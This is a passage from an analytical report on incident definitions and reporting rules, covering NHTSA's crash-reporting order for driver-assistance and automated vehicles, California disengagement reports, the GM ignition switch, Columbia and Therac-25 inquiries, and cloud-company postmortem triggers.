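| Death, or transport to a hospital for treatment | One day | One day | Five days |
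| Airbag deployment | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | One day | Five days | Five days, automated driving only |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" | One day, if involved | One day, if involved | Five days, if a vehicle hits them |
| Any other crash, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with a damage threshold |
| Any other crash, driver assistance | No report | No report | No report |
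| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Nothing to report that month | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |

The 2023 version also widened the meaning of "engaged" to include a failed attempt to switch the software on in the 30 seconds before a crash.

The 2025 damage threshold applies to only some minor automated-driving crashes. A company must report a minor crash if it reasonably expects the damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report less costly damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object. A robotaxi's scrape against a bollard is therefore reportable even if the repair costs $50. The main exemption is for crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car and the expected damage is $1,000 or less. Crashes with similarly small damage that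 the car helped to cause without touching anyone can also be exempt.

The $1,000 threshold requires some of the judgment that NHTSA had tried to avoid, because someone at the company has to estimate the repair cost. It also makes the definition depend on prices. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that repairing even a small bump can cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors. If repairs become more expensive and the threshold stays at $1,000, more crashes will become reportable each year.

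Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some crashes involving vulnerable road users. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a car using driver assistance, the car brakes, and a van hits it from behind. Nobody needs to go to the hospital and no airbag deploys. The company doesn't have to report this crash now, but under the earlier rule it had to do so within a day of hearing about it, because the cyclist had allegedly contributed to the crash.

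NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it wanted to focus on the types of report that had most informed its safety reviews. Duplicate reports had added little and sometimes made it unclear whether a crash was new. The one-day deadline had required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often did not follow up for several days.

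Even people who know the field well get details of the reporting rules wrong. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, welcomes the tow-away trigger for automated driving as a new addition, although both earlier versions of the order included it. It also says the damage threshold applies only to crashes in which the automated car was alone or hit something, but under the order, the damage threshold and those crash circumstances are separate grounds for a report. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) lists tow-away as a current trigger for driver assistance, a year after NHTSA removed it.

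### Counts before and after June 2025

Electrek's article has the most useful monthly figures. Electrek combined NHTSA's current and archived files, kept only the latest version of each report, and counted the crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. These make up about 85 percent of all driver assistance crashes in the files. The figure for the second half of 2025 is Electrek's full-year total minus its first-half total.

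| Period | Tesla crashes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2022 | 180 | 30 |
| January–June 2023 | 261 | 44 |
| January–June 2024 | 269 | 45 |
| January–June 2025 | 476 | 79 |
| July–December 2025 | 567 | 95 |
| January–June 2026 | 826 | 138 |

Reported crashes rose by 74 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the reporting rule changed on 16 June 2025. From then on, companies could leave out driver assistance crashes that had qualified only because of a tow-away or because a cyclist was involved without being hit. Electrek calls the comparison "apples-to-apples" because it covers the same months of each year, although most of the first period came before the change. The change should have lowered the later count, so the increase in comparable crashes is probably larger than 74 percent. Hypothetically, if one in five of the earlier crashes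 had qualified only on those grounds, the comparable total for early 2025 would be about 381, and the increase would be 117 percent.

Even the larger figure wouldn't show that the software had become more dangerous, because Tesla also had more cars on the road and more subscribers to its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. If the miles driven with the software on had doubled, a 74 percent increase would mean fewer reported crashes per mile, but Electrek notes that Tesla does not publish mileage that outsiders can check. As in the pump example, the definition and the number of events affect the count in opposite directions, and the public files don't contain enough data to measure either effect.

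Counts for the newest months are incomplete because some reports arrive late. When Electrek added the latest file, the count for May 2026 rose from 68 to 207. May had looked unusually safe in the earlier file, but the updated count made it the worst month on record.

Automated driving has a baseline but no equally clean series after the change. In analyses presented for NHTSA, Espeland (2026) and Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, count 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving engaged from July 2021 to June 2025, or about 31 a month. NHTSA now expects 5,425 such crashes a year, or about 452 a month, under a definition that leaves out some minor ones. The ratio of nearly 15 to 1 is only a rough guide, because the newer figure is a forecast and the baseline is a four-year average that includes early years with few robotaxis. Still,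 a narrower definition can't explain any of an increase. Growth in the fleet is the obvious explanation, though the figures don't rule out a change in how the cars drive.

NHTSA's full forecast is 9,574 reports a year:

| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, within five days | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, within five days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving, monthly | 2,615 |
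| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |

Minor crashes would still make up nearly half of the automated-driving reports, which suggests that the new threshold excludes few of them. The driver assistance figure of 3,704 looks high. Tesla's crashes from July 2025 to June 2026 add up to 1,393, so if Tesla still accounts for 85 percent of the total, the whole industry had about 1,640. NHTSA calls its figure a high-end estimate that allows for growth, but also says it is consistent with the reports the agency has been receiving. Late reports may explain some of the gap.

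NHTSA estimates that reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. About 5,600 of the hours saved come from eliminating whole categories of paperwork, including monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Under the old rule, the 114 companies on the previous list had to file at least 1,368 monthly reports a year even if no car crashed, so a raw count of reports from that period is a poor measure of crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the new estimate far too low because companies have to review every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones. Between 2018 and 2022, its members sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate rule, most of them presumably unrelated to driving software.

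A researcher who wanted to separate the effect of the new definition from the growth could apply the 2025 rule to the older records. This should be possible because the old rule for automated driving was wider, so the older records already include the crashes that would still count. Applying the old rule to newer records would not work, because the minor crashes that companies no longer report are missing. The obstacle is the quality of the records. In its comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complains that "minor damage" seems to mean a scratched bumper in one report and something like a broken rear windshield in another (IIHS, 2026). Companies can also withhold the written account of a crash as confidential, and Tesla has done so in 99.9 percent of its driver assistance reports.

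NHTSA also changed its charts of automated-driving crashes, which used to include cars equipped with such a system and now include only those in which the system was engaged. The agency acknowledges that companies sometimes confused the two kinds of system in earlier reports. A change in the charted counts across June 2025 may therefore result from the reporting rule, the charting rule or corrected labels, as well as from a change in the number of crashes.

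### The argument over near misses

If an automated car swerves around a child at the last moment, the order doesn't cover the event because there was no physical impact. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (2026), Marsh, who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, asked NHTSA to add a category for near misses that the software should have avoided and another for "avoidance success" events, in which the software prevented a crash.

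NHTSA refused because companies would have more to report. It also said that new types of report would work against its aim of focusing on those that had most informed its investigations. The agency has other sources, including owner complaints and media stories, and can investigate events that are not crashes. Companies must tell it about safety defects whatever the order requires.

NHTSA's experience is a fairly good argument for dropping the most trivial crashes. The agency had collected those since 2021, read thousands of reports, and concluded that "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to act on. Its experience is a weaker argument against collecting near misses, because the order never required reports of them, so the agency had none to use in its investigations.

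The argument about burden depends on what a near-miss report would contain. NHTSA allows two hours for each crash report, divided among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer, which comes to about $250 in labor. If there were 100 near misses for each of the 5,425 expected automated-driving crashes (an invented ratio), full reports on all of them would take more than a million hours a year. A monthly count of hard-braking events, which a car's computer can record by itself, would take far less work. European device makers do something similar when they report less serious incidents only as a trend.

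Definition is a harder problem than cost, because deciding how close a car came to an impact takes more judgment than deciding whether one happened. Marsh's definition would need a good deal of judgment, because it covers events that the software "contributed to, failed to prevent, or could have mitigated". It would also exclude cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. The manufacturer would presumably decide most of these questions, and would have an interest in finding few failures and many successes.

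Most of the better-known critics did not ask for near-miss reports. Consumer Reports wanted a stronger duty to detect crashes and fewer redactions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wanted a narrower definition, at least for research. In a study of robotaxis and similar vehicles, it had to discard 25 percent of NHTSA's records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It judged 78 percent of the rest milder than the crashes people usually report to the police. That left about 16 in every 100 records to compare with human drivers. IIHS proposed aligning the main rule with police reports, adding monthly mileage, and allowing a shorter form for minor crashes if NHTSA wants them for finding defects.

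The states want minor crashes reported because they can serve as warnings. Virginia's transport department, VDOT (2026), objects that companies no longer have to report low-damage crashes in which another driver rear-ends an automated car. It cites a 2021 study by N. J. Goodall, which found that drivers hit automated cars from behind at five times the national average rate, possibly because the cars brake unexpectedly. NHTSA has investigated such "phantom braking" in cars with driver assistance. AAMVA similarly calls the exemption an "at-fault filter" that hides crashes in which the automated car failed to avoid a foreseeable collision.

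NHTSA responds that it will still receive reports of serious crashes, such as those with an injury or a deployed airbag. That seems inadequate for detecting a braking problem, because whether a sudden stop ends in a scratched bumper or an injured neck depends largely on the speed and attention of the driver behind. The same flaw can therefore show up earlier and more often in minor crashes. Owners' complaints can fill part of the gap for privately owned cars, but not for empty robotaxis, which have no owner on board to file one.

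NHTSA used to emphasize early warning more. In its 2021 and 2023 orders, it called the vehicle safety law "preventive" and said that finding defects should not wait for injuries or deaths. The 2025 order is based on the same law but omits that passage. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to argue for a wider rule.

In the same notice, NHTSA rejected a request for mileage data because it does not design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This position is reasonable for a regulator looking for individual defects, but it means the public counts can't support most of the comparisons people make with them. When defending the 30-second window, though, NHTSA argued that changing it would make trends harder to compare with earlier versions.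 The changes it had made a year before also made that comparison harder.

### California's disengagement reports

California has more experience with reports of events that did not result in a crash. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report "disengagements" every year. The regulation defined these as occasions when the autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology had detected a failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

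The part about safe operation left much to the companies' judgment. Test drivers also take over to end a shift, to make way for an ambulance, or because they are nervous, and someone has to decide afterwards whether safety required it. In its first report, covering the period to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements, including 69 in which drivers took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. It would have reported 13 takeovers if it had counted only those that prevented a collision, and far more than 69 if it had counted every takeover.

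Apple's 2018 change in reporting criteria shows how much the choice of criteria matters. Apple had been reporting essentially every takeover, at a rate of roughly one or more per mile driven. When it began reporting only what it called "important disengagements," the rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles. The cars may have improved over those months, but improvement alone is very unlikely to explain a drop that large.

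Companies also tested in different places. A car on wide suburban roads meets fewer double-parked vans than one in central San Francisco, so the rates would not have been comparable even with identical criteria. Journalists still ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, which gave companies a reason to choose easy routes or to encourage test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would improve the figure but make the tests more dangerous.

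Rules the DMV proposed in 2025 would replace disengagements with more specific events. Companies would report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, vehicles that become immobilized on the road, and hard braking. VDOT notes that California also requires incident reports and mileage from operators of automated vehicles. Hard-braking counts should be easier to compare than disengagements because a sensor can measure braking the same way in every car, regardless of the company's judgment. They would still miss cases where the car fails to detect a pedestrian and the test driver gently steers away. The old definition covered such cases if the company judged the takeover necessary for safety.

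### Safety defects, faults and inadequate designs

Crash reports are supposed to help NHTSA find safety-related defects. Under US law, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify NHTSA and the vehicle's owners and provide a remedy. The law defines motor vehicle safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. A vehicle can therefore have a safety defect even if the factory built it exactly as designed.

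In cases against General Motors in the 1970s, federal appeals judges worked out much of what "defect" means. A 1975 case concerned pickup truck wheels that broke, often after owners had overloaded the trucks. The court held that a component is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, meaning more than a negligible number. Failures from foreseeable misuse count toward that number. The government did not have to identify the engineering cause. In a 1977 case, the court added that the law is meant to prevent serious injuries from defects.

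A safety defect is thus a condition that creates a risk, while the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes. One crash rarely proves a defect, and a company may have a defect to report before anyone has crashed. The manufacturer also makes the first decision about what is related to safety, and it can be badly wrong, as General Motors was when it treated a faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer convenience.

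Two international standards cover different causes of dangerous behavior in vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail, such as a damaged memory chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the intended function is inadequate. The specification may omit a situation its writers did not foresee, or the technology may not be capable enough.

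Suppose an emergency braking system fails to stop for a white trailer. If a broken cable had cut off the camera, ISO 26262 would cover the problem. ISO 21448 would apply if the camera and software worked as designed but could not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky, which the standard would call a triggering condition. The people in the car would notice no difference, but a company might record the two cases differently. An engineer looking for faults could close the second case as "working as designed", which a strict reading of IEEE's definition of "defect" would also allow.

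The distinction is useful to engineers because they can often deal with a fault by adding a backup component or correcting the code, while an inadequate design may need better sensors, more training data or a ban on using the system in certain weather. It is less useful for deciding what to report. It can also be hard to apply to software that learns from examples, since there may be no single wrong line of code and no specification detailed enough to settle whether the system should have recognized that particular trailer.

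The order avoids the difficulty because reporting depends only on whether there was a crash, and the legal concept of a defect includes both kinds of cause. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the court's 1975 decision did, and NHTSA uses the crash reports to check whether companies have designed for it. A pump maker in the United States can keep a harmless user error in its own files, but if a car hits a wall and its airbag opens while driver assistance is on, the carmaker must report the crash even if the driver was looking at a phone, is unhurt and admits fault.

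## Accident inquiries: how early warnings were classified at General Motors, NASA and the maker of the Therac-25

General Motors treated its faulty ignition switch as a customer convenience problem because its engineers believed drivers could still steer to the side of the road after the engine stalled. The switch turned so easily that a bump or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Chevrolet Cobalt that stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. GM did not report the defect to NHTSA until February 2014.

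### The convenience label at General Motors

In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas told a US Senate committee that GM had asked him to determine why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents (Los Angeles Times, *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*). He found that staff had marked the first Cobalt report in GM's problem-tracking system as a non-safety issue. He wrote that they generally did not regard stalls in moving cars as "an inherent safety problem", in a passage quoted by the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety (2014).

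In early 2005, GM considered remedies suited to an inconvenience. According to a page of the Valukas report posted online by the Center for Auto Safety (2016), a February notice warned dealers of possible stalls and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. A presentation the next month listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

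The engineers had overlooked that the airbags don't deploy when the switch is in the "off" or "accessory" position, so a driver whose car stalled and then hit a tree could be without an airbag. GM admitted that the switches had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links them to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

Valukas, as GM Authority (2014) quotes him, attributed the convenience label to staff not knowing that the airbags would fail. To them, the stalls seemed annoying but not dangerous. The label then probably helped to keep them ignorant. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that convenience issues got far less attention inside GM, and an engineer with little time for a nuisance is unlikely to ask what else stops working when the engine stalls.

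But the problem also reached people whose job was safety, and they did not solve it either. According to Insurance Journal (2014), a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. Investigators also struggled to explain why newer Cobalts didn't stall. A GM engineer had approved a different switch for cars from 2007 on, and the investigators never compared it with the old one. A safety label might have brought more people to the problem sooner, but they would still have had to think of comparing the switches.

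GM also had reason to know that its idea of a safety problem was too narrow. In a 1976 case about fuel plugs that failed in GM cars, Judge June Green said one obvious safety hazard was that the car "will stop running." The Center for Auto Safety cites the ruling in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* and complains that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury reports that GM had filed on the recalled models. Those reports concern the models and not the switch, so their number doesn't measure the defect, but they show that GM was sending information to the regulator while it treated the stalls as an inconvenience.

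NHTSA (2014) reviewed GM's documents and found that some training materials discouraged employees from using words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related". In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM agreed to disavow such statements in future training. The order is good evidence of how GM wanted employees to write, but it doesn't connect the guidance with any particular decision about the switch, so it can't show that the guidance led an engineer to call the stalls a convenience issue.

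In the order, GM also admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA of the defect within five working days, and it paid $35 million, the maximum penalty. The five days run from when the company determines that a defect is related to safety, so a company can postpone the deadline by postponing that decision. According to NHTSA, the responsible team at GM met on 17 December without agreeing to report the defect and did not meet again until 31 January. The order forbids GM to delay such a meeting on the grounds that it hasn't yet found the precise cause or a remedy. That commitment and the one about training have no end date, while most of the others lasted three years.

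### Foam strikes and the in-family label at NASA

Debris from the external fuel tank struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch in 2003 and led to its destruction. The shuttle's design requirements said that the tank should shed no debris from critical areas during launch, apart from small losses due to heating. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris hit the shuttle on every later flight, and that insulating foam from the tank probably accounted for most of the hits.

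NASA's most consequential label was "In-Flight Anomaly". A particular NASA organization had to resolve any problem with this label before the next launch or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. Staff also sorted events by whether they had seen them before. They called a problem "in-family" if they had experienced, analyzed and understood it, and this could include performance outside the limits if the program had approved it. A problem was "out-of-family" if performance was outside the expected range or nobody had experienced it before.

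| Flight | Event | NASA's classification |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known foam loss from the left "bipod ramp", where the tank attaches to the shuttle | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after repairs to the tiles |
| June 1992 | Third known ramp loss; largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history | In-Flight Anomalies, closed as an "accepted flight risk" by one office and "not considered a flight or safety issue" by another |
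| April 1993 | Tile damage over a large area | In-Flight Anomaly, closed as in-family |
| November 1997 | 109 hits wider than an inch | Out-of-family; anomaly closed ten missions later as an accepted risk |
| October 2002 | Sixth known ramp loss; foam hits a booster rocket | An "action", with no In-Flight Anomaly |
| January 2003 | Seventh known ramp loss; foam hits Columbia's wing | Out-of-family at first, then close to in-family |

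At the start of these 20 years, staff compared each foam strike with the requirement, which any large piece of foam violated. After enough damaged shuttles had landed safely, they compared new damage with earlier damage instead. They then classified a strike as "in-family" if it resembled earlier ones, and each safe landing added to the experience that made the next strike look familiar.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the term to the foam losses and to the damaged booster seals that preceded the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's engineers investigated many of the foam losses, drilled vent holes in the foam and gave reasons for flying again, so the process is not the same as carelessness. Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, wrote that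 the damaged seals were "a clue that something was wrong", but NASA took the flights that survived the damage as evidence of safety.

The October 2002 decision is the best-documented case of a label changing how a problem was handled. NASA's photo analysts recommended an In-Flight Anomaly, the label NASA had given every earlier ramp loss it noticed. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, and the due date slipped until after Columbia's planned return. Program rules required managers to discuss an anomaly at the next flight's readiness review, but not an open action. The documents for Columbia's review contain no discussion of the foam.

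It is less clear that the stronger label would have kept Columbia on the ground. NASA had launched a flight in 1992 with a foam anomaly still open, and after November 1997 it flew nine missions while it tested remedies for another. Managers were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which meant launching ten flights in under 16 months. This pressure may have led them to choose the weaker label as well as to keep flying.

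During Columbia's flight, correctly classifying the foam strike had little effect. Engineers noticed the strike the day after launch, and NASA's contractor classified it as out-of-family. NASA's procedures then required the engineers analyzing it to become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties under the shuttle managers. Instead, they worked as an informal group, and the managers gave them little guidance beyond a due date.

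In log entries over the next few days, managers compared the strike with earlier ones. On 22 January, a safety official told colleagues that he had heard it was "in-family", and NASA's top safety official left the matter to the shuttle managers. That morning NASA asked the military to prepare to photograph Columbia in orbit, then canceled the request within 90 minutes. Even after the accident, a senior manager said that the strike had not been "out of family" with previous problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*.

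Hierarchy and missing data explain at least as much of this as the label does. The engineers had sent their own request for photographs through their department, outside the usual mission channels, so managers treated it as a wish rather than an operational need. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said during the flight that there was "not much we can do about it". The engineers also lacked a clear picture of the impact and relied on a computer model that NASA had tested only on far smaller debris. The model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in tests.

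### When out-of-family behavior may be reclassified

In *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling* (December 2004), Nancy Leveson of MIT and Rich Katz of NASA proposed definitions that would make this drift harder. They objected that some organizations could call any anomaly in-family once someone had accepted or waived it, even if it did not meet the requirements. Under their definition, behavior is in-family only if it meets the requirements and specification limits, falls within the range of earlier samples and has the same underlying mechanism as the earlier events.

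To reclassify out-of-family behavior, engineers must first identify its mechanism and root cause, then work out how bad it could get and what that would mean for performance and safety. If they conclude that the requirement should change to include the behavior, it becomes in-family. Otherwise it remains out-of-family, even if it has happened many times without harm.

The definition also covers behavior that meets the specification. In one test, a chip was within the 25-milliamp limit on total leakage, and leaked less than 2.5 milliamps on one measure. But it stood out from other chips from the same wafer, and failure analysis found a fault in it.

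Under these definitions, foam loss would have stayed out-of-family for the shuttle's entire history, because NASA never established why the foam came off. Leveson and Katz allow waivers, but only after analysis has proved that performance and safety are acceptable. NASA would have had to find the cause, stop flying or openly break its own rule. Applying the same requirement to minor anomalies could be very expensive, because someone would have to find the root cause of every unusual reading.

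### The Therac-25: malfunctions as routine

The Therac-25 radiation machine could stop a treatment in two ways. After a "suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine, but after a "pause", the operator could resume up to five times by pressing the P key. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 machines were in use. In several of these overdoses the machine merely paused, which indicated to the operator that the problem was minor.

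Many Therac-25 error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the manuals did not explain. The messages appeared very often, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. Reporting every malfunction would have produced a great many reports, and readers who didn't know what the numbers meant couldn't have picked out the dangerous ones.

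In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw "Malfunction 54", a treatment pause and a display showing that far too little radiation had been delivered. She pressed P, as she normally did. The clinic's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken, so she couldn't see or hear that the patient was in pain. He should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months after the accident.

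Four months before this accident, Canada's radiation regulator had asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. A suspension could have spared the Tyler patient a second exposure, but not the first, which happened before the message appeared. Another Tyler patient died after a single exposure three weeks later. The software errors and the lack of independent hardware protection caused the overdoses, but the pause label plausibly made some of them worse and hid how serious the problem was.

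AECL's replies to hospitals had an effect similar to that of the pause label. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL blamed a switch that senses the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the fault. The company modified the switch and said safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

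When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a patient's burns, AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff believed this partly because of the claimed improvement, and recorded the cause as unknown. Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, says AECL told him after the first accident there that it knew of no overexposures. Each hospital therefore treated its case as the first. Hager and the operator found the cause only after the second Tyler accident, by repeating her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. If she corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, parts of the machine stayed set for the wrong treatment.

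The US malfunction rule was already in force and was broad enough to cover these events. But only manufacturers and importers had to report, and AECL thought an overdose was impossible. Hospitals had no duty to report to AECL or the FDA until Congress changed the law in 1990. The FDA first heard of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, and apparently learned of the earlier Georgia overdose only after that. Government auditors found that the agency knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. A wider definition of malfunction would have done little to increase reporting, because the main obstacles were that hospitals didn't have to report and AECL didn't believe an overdose could happen.

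The FDA knew of a problem in Ontario. It put the resulting recall in Class II, a category that includes cases where serious harm is unlikely, and AECL's letter to US users did not mention that a patient had been injured. In 1987, after four more overdoses, the FDA moved the machine to Class I, the most serious category.

The same software flaw was only a nuisance on the older Therac-20, which had hardware to block an unsafe beam. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students started using it, then stopped tripping for months. Physicist Frank Borger connected this with the software flaw after he heard about the Tyler accidents. A wide definition of an anomaly would have captured the blown fuses years earlier, but someone would still have had to guess that they had anything to do with the safety of a different machine.

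### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Investigators know after an accident which warning mattered. When GM asked Valukas why the recall had taken so long, it was already assuming that the cars needed one. An engineer in 2005 had to pick out the ignition switch complaints without that hindsight, from among many others that were presumably mostly about problems that never killed anyone.

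Inquiries also start from disasters, so they can't measure how often a label is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker labels 1,000 problems "convenience" and 100 "safety", and that two of the convenience problems and five of the safety problems later kill people. Inquiries into the two deadly convenience problems would both find a mistaken label. Yet a safety problem would be 25 times as likely to prove deadly as a convenience problem, so the labels would separate more dangerous problems from less dangerous ones fairly well. Judging GM's practice would require a sample of all the problems it labeled as non-safety issues, including those that stayed harmless.

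The evidence from the shuttle is better because investigators could count some of the harmless cases. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA managers saw slides that cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam, including three with known ramp losses. Only the flights with ramp losses provide much evidence about the danger of a ramp loss. If p is the chance that such a loss destroys a shuttle, the chance of three safe landings in a row is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 63 percent. By the same threshold, even the six losses that the board eventually identified before Columbia's last flight are compatible with a p of up to 39 percent. Both figures assume that ramp losses are independent and equally dangerous. NASA could have worked out that the safe landings were very weak evidence of safety without knowing what would happen to Columbia.

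NASA also underestimated how often the ramp lost foam. Its headquarters safety office reported a 99 percent chance that none would come off the same area again. The board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. Two had gone unnoticed until the board asked NASA to review old images. Five of the seven were on Columbia, probably because NASA had pictures of the area from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but from only 14 of Discovery's 30.

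In December 1988, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch, and mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm the next day. Fourteen years later, managers declined to have Columbia inspected. Normalization could explain the difference. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments make that more plausible, because people saw less danger after a near miss. But the comparison is rough, since Columbia carried no robotic arm on its last flight and would have been harder to inspect.

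The three accounts also differ in how independent they are. Valukas was chairman of GM's outside law firm. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board argues that NASA had "normalized" both the foam and the Challenger seals, so the board's agreement with her theory is not a separate test of it. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents were never officially investigated. She and Turner had to infer much about AECL's management and software development from letters and lawsuits.

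These sources best support causal claims about labels with written consequences, such as a pause that the operator can clear with one key or an "action" that managers need not discuss before a launch. It is plausible that labels also made people pay less attention, but that effect is harder to separate from other causes. At NASA, budget cuts are a serious rival explanation. They had weakened both the safety staff and the teams that filmed launches, and better definitions would not have provided more analysts or sharper pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis, even when they had the tools for it.

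An organization that labels a hazard accurately still has to decide how much risk to take. After the Columbia accident, NASA launched the shuttle Discovery with another foam ramp on its tank, although, according to The Space Review, the agency knew that the ramp posed a risk.

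## Practitioner records: when cloud companies write a postmortem

The inquiries into Columbia and the ignition switch began after people had died. Companies that run large online services routinely investigate much smaller failures, including outages of a few minutes, and their own engineers write the account. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what staff did about it, its root causes and the follow-up actions. AI developers have borrowed the format for some problems with model behavior. Online service companies mostly decide for themselves which incidents deserve a postmortem, and several have published their rules.

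### The vocabulary of an outage

*Incident Management*, in the public staff handbook of the software-hosting company GitLab, defines incidents as anomalous conditions that lead, or may lead, to degraded service or an outage and that require human intervention. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, leaves more to its employees' judgment. According to its *What is an Incident?*, the company responds to any unplanned disruption that any employee thinks needs a coordinated response. The first responder is usually the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to answer automatic alerts at any hour. Someone then grades the incident's impact by giving it a severity level, with level 1 usually the worst.

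Engineers judge the service over a longer period against a service-level objective, a target such as "99.9 percent of requests succeed each month". The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget, the amount of failure the target allows. In a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, that equals 43.2 minutes of complete downtime. While a team has some of its error budget left, it can risk releasing new features quickly. Once the team has used it up, it is supposed to slow down and work on reliability. This approach treats some failure as normal, but a maker of radiation machines could hardly treat overdoses that way.

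Google wants its postmortems to be "blameless". The writer assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, and asks why that information was incomplete or wrong. Google argues that people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. The immunity for pilots who report to ASRS serves the same purpose, but that immunity is a written rule, while blamelessness depends more on how managers behave.

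### Triggers based on harm, effort and discretion

Google expects a postmortem after any significant undesirable event. Teams have some flexibility, but the company lists these common triggers:

| Trigger | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Downtime or degradation that users can see, beyond a threshold | Harm |
| Any loss of data | Harm, with no minimum |
| The on-call engineer had to intervene, for example by undoing a release | Effort |
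| The problem took longer than a set time to resolve | Mostly effort |
| Monitoring failed, which usually means that a person found the problem | How staff found out |
| A stakeholder asks for a postmortem | Discretion |

The list comes from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*. Google has since published a completely rewritten edition, so its current triggers may differ.

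The effort triggers can catch near misses. If an engineer undoes a faulty release before any user notices, the incident still counts because someone had to intervene, even though nobody was harmed. A hospital with the same rule would require a written account whenever a nurse had to restart a pump, whether or not the patient was at risk.

The device and crash rules have no equivalent of the monitoring trigger. When Ford failed to detect a crash, it had nothing to report until someone else told it. Under Google's rule, failing to detect a problem is a reason to write a postmortem. *Google SRE Book*, a set of reading notes by ontitansshoulder, records the advice that postmortems are "even more valuable" for incidents that did not set off an alert, because they probably point to gaps in monitoring.

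Other companies decide mainly by severity. GitLab's *Incident Review* requires a postmortem, which GitLab calls a review, after every user-facing incident in the top two of its four severity levels. Staff can request one for a less severe incident by adding a label.

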